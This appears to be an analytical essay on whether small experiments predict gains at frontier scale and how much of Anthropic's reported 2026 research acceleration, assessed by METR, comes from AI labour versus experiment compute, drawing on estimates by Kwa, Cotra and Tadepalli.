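A method with a higher ceiling can look worse in a short test. Suppose two methods start from zero and B is 1. One reaches half of its 50% ceiling after 1,000 GPU-hours, while the other reaches half of its 60% ceiling after 3,000.

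| GPU-hours | Score with the 50% ceiling | Score with the 60% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 33% | 24% |
| 9,000 | 45% | 45% |
| 16,000 | 47% | 51% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 58% |

Khatri and colleagues found that training on smaller batches of problems gave better results at first but then fell behind, while letting the model write longer answers slowed early progress but raised the final score. Some details also changed the maximum score training could reach by a surprising amount. In one comparison, calculating the model's last layer with greater numerical precision raised that maximum from 52% to 61%.

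Training with ScaleRL, a reinforcement learning recipe, was predictable enough that early results could be used to forecast later ones. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run correctly predicted its course up to 100,000. Three repeated runs suggested a margin of error of about two percentage points for the ceiling, the level at which the curve predicts performance will flatten out.

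This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can be predictable, but it doesn't show that tiny tests are enough. The forecast extended only to twice the amount of training covered by its data, and it was for a longer run of the same model, not a larger model. Comparisons between methods used about 4,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours each, or 4–16% of the largest run. At $2 per GPU-hour, a 16,000-hour test would cost $32,000, and the newer chips in this study probably cost more. If tests have to be a tenth of full size, a laboratory with compute for ten full runs can do 100 tests, rather than the 10,000 it could do if a thousandth of full size were enough.

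### Gains that appear only at scale

Gundlach and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against relying on small tests. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team tried to reproduce this gain by removing modern components from small models one at a time. Together, all the changes they tested, including the transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested brought the total to about 76 times.

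"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" concludes that most of the efficiency gain that small experiments failed to account for appears only in larger models. The paper compares transformers with LSTMs, the networks that language researchers commonly used before 2017, at several sizes. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach a modest loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending both curves to 2023 compute levels gives a factor of 352 for the switch to early transformers. The Chinchilla correction, which changed the balance between model size and training data, contributes another factor of 3.7. These two changes account for 88% of the total gain the paper could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

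Almost all the other changes gave about the same gain at every size, usually less than a factor of two. A laboratory relying on small tests could therefore have found most of the improvements but underestimated the most important ones. Because the gains also overlapped, multiplying the separate results predicted a factor of 21.7, while the changes together achieved 7.9. Testing ideas separately can thus overstate the gain from a full recipe.

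The factor of 352 is uncertain because the largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might have helped the LSTMs. They also found the transformer's growing advantage by running a series of small models, which weakens the case against small tests, although a single small run would have badly understated that advantage.

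Some changes that improve large models look harmful in small experiments. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) distinguishes compute-independent advances, which help at every scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large models. One of its compute-dependent examples is sparse attention. In a transformer, attention compares each token with the others in the text, so n tokens need about n² comparisons. Sparse attention makes only about n√n, which is 32 times fewer for a text of 1,000 tokens and 1,000 times fewer for a million. But the model also loses some of the connections between words. In short texts, the comparisons are a small part of the total work, so this loss can outweigh the saving.

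Sanderson and colleagues tested sparse attention in two small models. At about 50 million parameters, it needed nearly twice the compute of the standard method to reach the same loss. At 110 million, they report that the two methods needed almost the same compute. From published results on larger models and longer texts, they estimate that sparse attention makes training about five to seven times as efficient. A laboratory that had tested it only at 50 million parameters would have dropped it.

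The figures for the 110-million-parameter model are slightly inconsistent, because sparse attention ended with a lower loss than the standard method and so should have counted as more efficient. Whichever figure is right, sparse attention did much better in this model than in the smaller one.

Tests that measure only training compute can also miss benefits that appear when the model is used. Multi-query attention, another of Sanderson and colleagues' examples, saves memory by sharing data between parts of the network. It needed about 50% more compute than the standard method at 50 million parameters and 7% more at 110 million. But in the paper that introduced it, the method made the step that produces text about 12 times as fast, which is very important to a company with many users.

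A laboratory can catch some of these changes by looking at the trend instead of a single result. Suppose a new method is half as efficient as the old one in a run of 10¹⁸ operations, and its relative efficiency improves by a factor of 1.6 with each tenfold increase in compute. If that trend continues, the new method will become more efficient than the old one between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations.

| Operations in each run | Efficiency relative to the old method |
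|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.3 |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.5 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.8 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.3 |
| 10²² | 3.3 |
| 10²⁴ | 8.4 |

The old method does better in all three of the smallest runs, but the trend across them suggests that the new one will overtake it soon after 10¹⁹ operations. If the results at 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ are each off by a factor of 1.2 in opposite directions, the forecast for 10²⁴ ranges from about 3 to 25. This range is very wide, but even its lowest value would justify a larger test. The approach fails when the trend is too weak to distinguish from the noise, or when a method needs abilities that small models lack.

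### Better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips

Gains that depend on scale could also limit what automated researchers achieve without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms improve capabilities only when there is enough training compute to exploit them. Automated researchers might then discover much better algorithms but see little benefit until the laboratory bought more chips.

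They also offer a more optimistic explanation of the same history. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large models because they expected training compute to keep growing. If the stock of chips stopped growing, researchers could look for methods that work well at the existing scale. Past data can't easily separate the two explanations, because compute grew throughout the period.

### Small tests that choose the wrong winner

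Some methods have a larger advantage in small models than in large ones. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025) compared ten carefully tuned optimisers. Muon and similar methods were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

This conflicts with the earlier finding that Muon saved much more compute and that the saving grew slightly with model size. Differences in how well each team tuned AdamW could explain much of the gap, as they did in Xin's tests of Muon-SW. Published experiments therefore disagree on whether Muon's benefit grows or shrinks with scale, even though it is one of the most closely studied recent methods. Ma also found that the ranking of two optimisers could change near the end of a run, as the learning rate fell, which is another risk of stopping tests early.

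Sanderson and colleagues also found that gains shrank in a larger model. Three changes they call compute-independent together made training 3.5 times as efficient at 50 million parameters, but only 1.8 times as efficient at 110 million. A test at the smaller size would therefore have correctly shown that the changes help, but overstated how much they help at the larger size.

Choices about data can be just as sensitive to scale. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examines how often to repeat a small dataset during training. Repeating Wikipedia-derived text 36 times worked better than repeating it 24 times in a model with 35 million parameters, but clearly worse in one with 80 million.

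Small models do better at comparing whole datasets. In *DataDecide*, Smith, Koh and Dodge (2025) trained models on 25 datasets and found that the ranking at 150 million parameters picked the better of two datasets for a 1-billion-parameter model about 80% of the time. The accuracy of these predictions depended heavily on how they scored the small models. Very small models often do no better than chance on standard benchmarks, so those scores are little help in comparing datasets. When Smith and colleagues measured how much probability a model gave to the correct answers, they could predict the better dataset more than 80% of the time on several benchmarks, with 0.01% of the large model's compute.

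Better practice can also make small runs more informative. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), which draws on more than 20,000 training runs, reports that the rankings of data recipes on small and large models were only moderately similar at standard learning rates, with a correlation below 0.75. Training the small models with much lower learning rates raised the correlation above 0.92. This improvement came from research skill, not extra chips, which supports the view that better researchers could learn more from the same compute. However, the experiments only went up to 1 billion parameters, which is far below frontier scale.

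### Karpathy's autoresearch

Automated researchers can run many small tests, so they depend heavily on whether the results carry over to large scale. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, released a system called autoresearch. In it, an AI agent repeatedly edits the code that trains a small language model, runs it for a few minutes, and keeps the change if the loss falls.

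*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, or one for every 35 experiments. According to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*, the agent found that a multiplier was missing from the attention calculation, and it improved the starting weights and the weight decay schedule. Karpathy, an expert in this kind of work, had overlooked these problems.

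Karpathy doesn't appear to have published the cost. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, puts the price of a machine with eight H100s at about $24 an hour. At that rate, two days would cost about $1,150 if the agent used all eight chips, or about $150 if it used one.

The agent worked on a 12-layer model from Karpathy's nanochat project, and Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to the project's 24-layer model. The time to match GPT-2 fell by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The guide *Nanochat* gives training times of about five minutes for the smaller model and two hours for the larger one, so the improvements carried over to a run roughly 24 times as long. That is a useful result, but the difference in scale between these two models is small compared with the difference between either of them and a frontier model.

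Whether the improvements carry over to larger models matters far more than the cost of finding them. On the 24-layer model, they save about $5 per run, so it would take more than 200 runs to recover the $1,150 spent finding them. An 11% saving on a run costing several hundred million dollars would be worth tens of millions. But frontier laboratories have probably already fixed problems like a missing multiplier. Karpathy expects these laboratories to use many agents to tune small models and then "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales", which would still take compute at each step.

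### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Anthropic tried an idea from small models on a model it sold. Its agents had worked on the problem described earlier, training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine agents based on Opus 4.6 for five days. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion, so each training run took less than two hours.

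The team didn't report how many runs the agents made. If each agent had kept one two-hour run going throughout the 800 hours of work, they would have made about 400 runs, but shorter or parallel runs could have made the total much higher. The project's $18,000 cost included the use of the AI models.

The researchers then tried two of the agents' methods on new kinds of data, maths and coding, using the same small models. The best method worked on both. The other worked on maths but failed on coding because it relied on the strong model's own first guesses, which were much less accurate there.

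The team tested one method at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4. On small models, this method had closed 78% of the gap between the weak and strong models, compared with 97% for the best method. On Sonnet 4, it raised the score by half a percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance. The researchers suspect that the way they asked Sonnet 4 for its preferences was too simple, but they didn't try the alternatives. One attempt with a method that wasn't the best doesn't show that the agents' ideas generally fail in large models, but there is also no evidence yet that the 97% result on small models translates into a gain at production scale.

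The agents may also have rejected good ideas because they tested them on small models. Approaches based on reinforcement learning, or on putting examples in the prompt, mostly failed because the models weren't capable enough. The researchers think some of these approaches might work on stronger models, but testing this would require the larger experiments the agents had avoided.

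## What Anthropic's faster progress in 2026 shows about compute

Agents can test hundreds of ideas on small models for a few thousand dollars, but a laboratory benefits only if its best models then improve sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, provides the most detailed outside evidence on whether they do.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Their main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as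 they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. The estimate also relies on models that outsiders can't use. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate, without the newest internal models, was about 1.7. With only the public models, one could still argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, and that the trend was otherwise unchanged. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

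METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors probably mattered more when the pace first picked up in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even someone who had seen all the evidence might still have to guess AI's share.

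Anthropic's own figures are close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, the central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. These figures all come from Anthropic's data, so they don't independently confirm each other.

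### What METR says about compute

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but that leaves open whether compute for experiments grew faster. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of a critique by Karthik Tadepalli, lists only one other statement in METR's assessment that bears on experiment compute, which is that METR saw no significant bottleneck in it over the next twelve months.

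METR also found neither another bottleneck nor strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration in that period. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion.

"No bottleneck" can mean that Anthropic's researchers need little more compute than they have, or that they need much more and the company can buy it. Tadepalli reads it the second way, and remarks by Anthropic's staff fit that reading. One researcher said people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which work. Another said AI let them try many more experiments at once. A third said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

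Trying ten ideas instead of one takes ten times as many runs, so researchers who work this way need either more experiment compute or smaller experiments. The third remark supports both the view that compute limits progress and the view that good ideas are scarce, but it doesn't show which shortage is worse.

METR planned to examine how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, which might have helped, but Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

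### From eight times the code to less than twice the progress

Anthropic reported in 2026 that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code as in earlier years. In a July 2026 research note for METR, Thomas Kwa worked out what this could mean for research as a whole, reducing the eightfold figure in two steps.

First, researchers do more than write code. Suppose they used to spend half their time on it, and AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest model, a researcher's output is then:

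output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

Eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.83, times the output. This estimate hardly changes if code and other work are better or worse substitutes than the formula assumes. Kwa's estimates for a wide range of cases fall between 2.75 and 2.91. If code and other work are strong complements, researchers would write eight times as much code only if AI had made coding at least 23 times as fast, which would also free a lot of time for other work. If they are close substitutes, AI would need to make coding only about four times as fast, but researchers would then spend nearly all their time coding.

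In the second step, research also needs experiments. Kwa uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Here, "progress" means the pace of algorithmic progress, "compute" means experiment compute, and "labour" takes into account how fast people effectively work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold productivity gain as being as useful as employees doing four hours of work, including thinking and meetings, in every hour. With compute unchanged, progress scales with labour to the power of 0.55, so 2.83 times the labour gives 1.77 times the progress. Doubling progress would take about 3.5 times the labour.

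Kwa also gives code output for earlier quarters, and the same two steps turn each figure into a predicted pace.

| Quarter | Code per contributor | Researcher output | Pace of progress with compute unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |

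Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, though. In an earlier METR trial, open-source developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a wide margin of error. If the same is true at Anthropic, and AI helps less with the most important code, Kwa's range for researcher output falls to 1.84 to 2.08, and progress would be about 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. Researchers may also use AI to write programs they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. But AI probably helps with more than code. If it made the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, the predicted pace would rise from 1.77 to 1.9. Kwa's final estimate for researcher output is about 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree with the argument.

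METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured part of this gain more directly in a small experiment. METR gave participants eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and randomly assigned each of them Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. By Greenblatt's formula, 1.8 times the labour would speed up progress by a factor of 1.38 if compute stayed the same. The experiment compared two AI models, so the gain over working without AI should be larger. But testing changes to the script takes little compute, and AI may help less with research that depends on long training runs.

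### Cotra's estimate of how much faster researchers have become

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, does the calculation in reverse in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra starts from capabilities that improve twice as fast, works out how much more productive Anthropic's researchers must be, and gets a much larger figure than Kwa's.

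Capabilities improve because of better algorithms and more training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, all of the extra progress has to come from algorithms. If each supplied half of the old pace, doubling the total from 1 to 2 requires algorithmic progress to triple, from 0.5 to 1.5. If algorithms supplied two thirds of the old pace, algorithmic progress must rise by a factor of 2.5. Because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

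Cotra then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the speed of progress in algorithms rises with the square root of labour. Making that progress two to three times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour (2² to 3²).

The required gain in labour also grows over time, because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Suppose research effort, the combined effect of labour and compute, previously had to double every year to keep progress steady. At twice the pace, it would have to quadruple every year. If hiring and new chips still double it, AI has to supply the other doubling, which takes four times as much labour each year if progress rises with the square root of labour. Cotra therefore thinks the gain in labour may now be about tenfold, close to the roughly twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report informally.

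Such reports are weak evidence. Kwa recalls a METR study in which developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff do, but the study shows that people can misjudge even the direction of the effect.

Better AI makes researchers faster, and they in turn build better AI. Cotra writes that if this acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reads the assessment in much the same way. But the equal-weights formula behind the estimate sets no upper limit on progress. If labour and compute are complements, the trend from the first doubling is weak evidence about the fourth. The estimate also assumes that experiment compute stayed on its earlier path as progress sped up.

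### Tadepalli's objection

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the company would have been unlikely to keep experiment compute on that path. A laboratory has a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments when its researchers become more productive.

This follows from Greenblatt's formula, in which an extra chip adds 0.45 × progress/compute to progress. If labour doubles while compute stays the same, progress and the value of an extra chip both rise by a factor of 1.46. If chips cost the same as before, the laboratory should keep adding them to its experiments until the value of one more falls back to its price, which happens when experiment compute has also doubled.

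| Change | Pace of progress |
|---|---|
| Labour doubles | 1.46 times |
| Experiment compute doubles | 1.37 times |
| Both double | 2 times |

There is no single correct way to divide the credit for the last row between labour and compute. Labour adds 0.46 and compute 0.54 if labour doubles first, but labour adds 0.63 and compute 0.37 if compute doubles first. Dividing the gain on a logarithmic scale gives the same split in either order, 55% for labour and 45% for compute, which are their exponents in the formula.

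Tadepalli applies this division to the 80% that METR credits to AI. AI's direct share is then 0.55 × 80%, or 44%, and experiment compute's share is 36%. The other 20% is still attributed to the unexplained factors that METR had already set aside.

This would require only a modest surge in experiment compute. If labour and compute grew together and account for 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, each must be about 1.7 times its old trend level. If compute had stayed on its old trend, the same improvement in AI would have raised the pace of progress to about 1.5 times its old level instead of 1.9.

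Tadepalli's argument also lowers Cotra's estimate of researcher productivity. If compute grew in step with labour, doubling or tripling the speed of algorithmic progress would take two to three times the labour, rather than four to nine times. The twelvefold gain that staff report would then look much too high, while Kwa's estimate of about 2.5 would fit well.

Anthropic certainly had more compute in 2026. By the figures given earlier, its compute bill in the second quarter was more than three times its 2025 quarterly average. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the company's revenue growth at about tenfold a year and notes that revenue pays for more compute. But much of this compute serves customers, and compute triples every year anyway, according to Kwa. The extra compute can help explain an acceleration only if it made experiment compute grow faster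 than before, and no public figure shows whether it did.

### Chip prices and the speed of reallocation

The 44% figure holds only if a laboratory can double its experiment compute without paying more per chip, which Tadepalli concedes is probably false. Extra chips for experiments must be bought or taken from training or serving customers, and each is likely to cost more than the last. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had significantly less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, so taking chips away from paying customers may have been especially costly for Anthropic.

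Suppose the cost of an extra chip rises by a factor m each time experiment compute doubles. When labour rises by a factor K, the best response is then to raise compute by a smaller factor:

K^(0.55/(0.55 + log₂ m))

With m = 1, the exponent is 1 and compute rises as much as labour. With m = 2, the exponent is 0.35, so a doubling of labour leads to only 28% more compute. The table applies this relationship to the 80% that AI and compute share.

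| Rise in the cost of an extra chip per doubling | Extra experiment compute when labour doubles | AI's share of the acceleration | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 36% |
| 1.5 times | 40% | 57% | 23% |
| 2 times | 28% | 62% | 18% |
| 2.5 times | 23% | 64% | 16% |
| 4 times | 16% | 68% | 12% |

Tadepalli's headline claim that AI's share is below half fails if the cost of an extra chip rises by just 15% per doubling. The weaker claim that some of the credit belongs to compute is more robust. According to Barlark, Tadepalli finds that AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost rises about 2.5-fold per doubling. This 80% appears to be a share of the credit AI splits with compute, which corresponds to the 64% in the table. AI could get the full 80% of the acceleration only if experiment compute had not risen above its trend at all.

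Tadepalli's case is stronger if researchers and chips are more complementary than Greenblatt's formula assumes, meaning that a shortage of either limits the other more. A laboratory would then have to buy more chips to benefit from its faster researchers. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would in that case stay below 75% even if the cost of an extra chip rose fourfold per doubling.

Anthropic may also have been too slow to adjust how it allocated compute. For this to give AI 80% of the shared credit, the company would have had to make less than a third of the best adjustment a full year after the acceleration began. Tadepalli would be "shocked" if leading laboratories paid so little attention to how they allocate compute. This seems right for chips a company already has, since it can move them between projects quickly. However, the best allocation was changing fast. Code per contributor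 more than tripled between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, and a new data centre usually takes longer than that to build, so Anthropic could have been behind all year without being careless.

Labour's exponent of 0.55 is also uncertain. If it were 0.9, AI's share would be at least 72% however much compute the company added. But Epoch AI's estimates suggest that laboratories spend more on R&D compute than on staff. If spending reflects how much each input adds to progress, labour's exponent should be lower than 0.55. If it were one third, AI's direct share would fall to 27% at constant chip prices.

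Tadepalli and METR may partly be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought chips for extra experiments only because AI had made its researchers faster, then AI also caused that part of the acceleration, and crediting AI with 80% of the total is reasonable. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have counted this way. But the narrower division is the useful one for judging whether compute is a limit, because it shows how much of the speed-up would have happened without the extra chips.

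The difference also matters for applying Anthropic's safety policy, which, as Cotra describes it, has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Progress has to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause has to plausibly be AI's automation of research, not an acceleration in compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed this threshold. Tadepalli's division makes that harder to judge, because the policy would need a rule for compute that the company bought because of AI.

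### A late start on reinforcement learning

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist attributes the break in Anthropic's trend to large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later than OpenAI, and gives automated research little role.

A new training stage can bring fast gains for a while because it starts from so little compute. If a laboratory uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning, it can increase that amount tenfold while raising the total by only 9%. It cannot do this many times before reinforcement learning takes up most of the budget. *METR Time Horizons* makes a similar point about the length of tasks that AI models can complete. That length had been growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. *METR Time Horizons* predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable part of compute spending.

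This could be true even though METR has ruled out faster growth in training compute, since a shift towards reinforcement learning need not change the total much. But METR also saw Anthropic's training compute broken down by type of training, so its staff could have noticed such a shift. They haven't published any conclusions from that breakdown.

The comparison with other companies gives the explanation some support. If OpenAI's models had their jump earlier, combining all developers' models should smooth out the break, and METR's estimate does fall from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes them. METR says the gap could also exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

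A late start explains the faster progress in 2025 better than it explains the whole period. METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and by October 2026 the faster pace had lasted a year. Gains from catching up should fade, whereas gains from AI's help should persist or grow as the AI improves. Another year of scores would therefore help separate the two explanations, but only if the benchmarks still have room for improvement, and many of those Anthropic uses are close to saturated.

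### Why growing compute hides a limit

Whichever explanation is right, the acceleration happened while Anthropic was adding chips. A limit from experiment compute would show most clearly if labour rose and compute did not. The constant-elasticity formula from earlier sections shows how much less we can learn when both rise. Suppose algorithmic progress became 2.5 times as fast, which is in the middle of Cotra's range, and labour and experiment compute have equal weights. The table gives the increase in labour that would explain this speedup for different values of σ, the elasticity of substitution.

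| Experiment compute relative to its old trend | Labour needed, σ = 1 | Labour needed, σ = 0.7 | Labour needed, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6.3 times | 12 times | impossible |
| 1.5 times | 4.2 times | 4.8 times | 7.5 times |
| 2 times | 3.1 times | 3.2 times | 3.3 times |
| 2.5 times | 2.5 times | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |

If compute kept to its old trend, the episode would be strong evidence against a low ceiling, and would rule out a σ of 0.5, which has a ceiling of 2. If compute rose as much as labour, the episode would be no evidence about σ, because 2.5 times as much of both inputs gives 2.5 times the progress however poorly one substitutes for the other. Even in the third row, one would have to measure researchers' productivity to within a few per cent to distinguish the three columns, and current estimates range from about 2 to 12.

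The top row also shows that, with unchanged compute, a 2.5-fold acceleration would require a twelvefold gain in labour if σ were 0.7, a value often used by people who expect compute to limit progress. The same acceleration could therefore come from very productive researchers who were already short of compute for experiments, or from moderately productive ones who had plenty. The staff reports provide little evidence about which explanation is right.

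METR's finding that no bottleneck is in sight for twelve months has the same limitation, because it is a forecast for a company that expects to keep buying chips. To apply to a software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips stays fixed, the forecast would have to hold after the company stopped buying them. The public version of the assessment doesn't address that case.

Better data may come from the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research is done by AI and how laboratories allocate their compute. Quarterly figures for both would show which row of the table applies, if they separated the compute used for experiments from the compute used for training and for the inference that runs the AI researchers.

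A limit on research compute would be a more direct test. The AI Futures Project has proposed caps on both R&D compute and training compute, and Tadepalli thinks the Anthropic episode strengthens the case for them. If research slowed sharply under such a cap while the AI researchers kept improving, experiments would have been the constraint. If research kept accelerating, the cap would have failed because better researchers had made up for the reduced compute.
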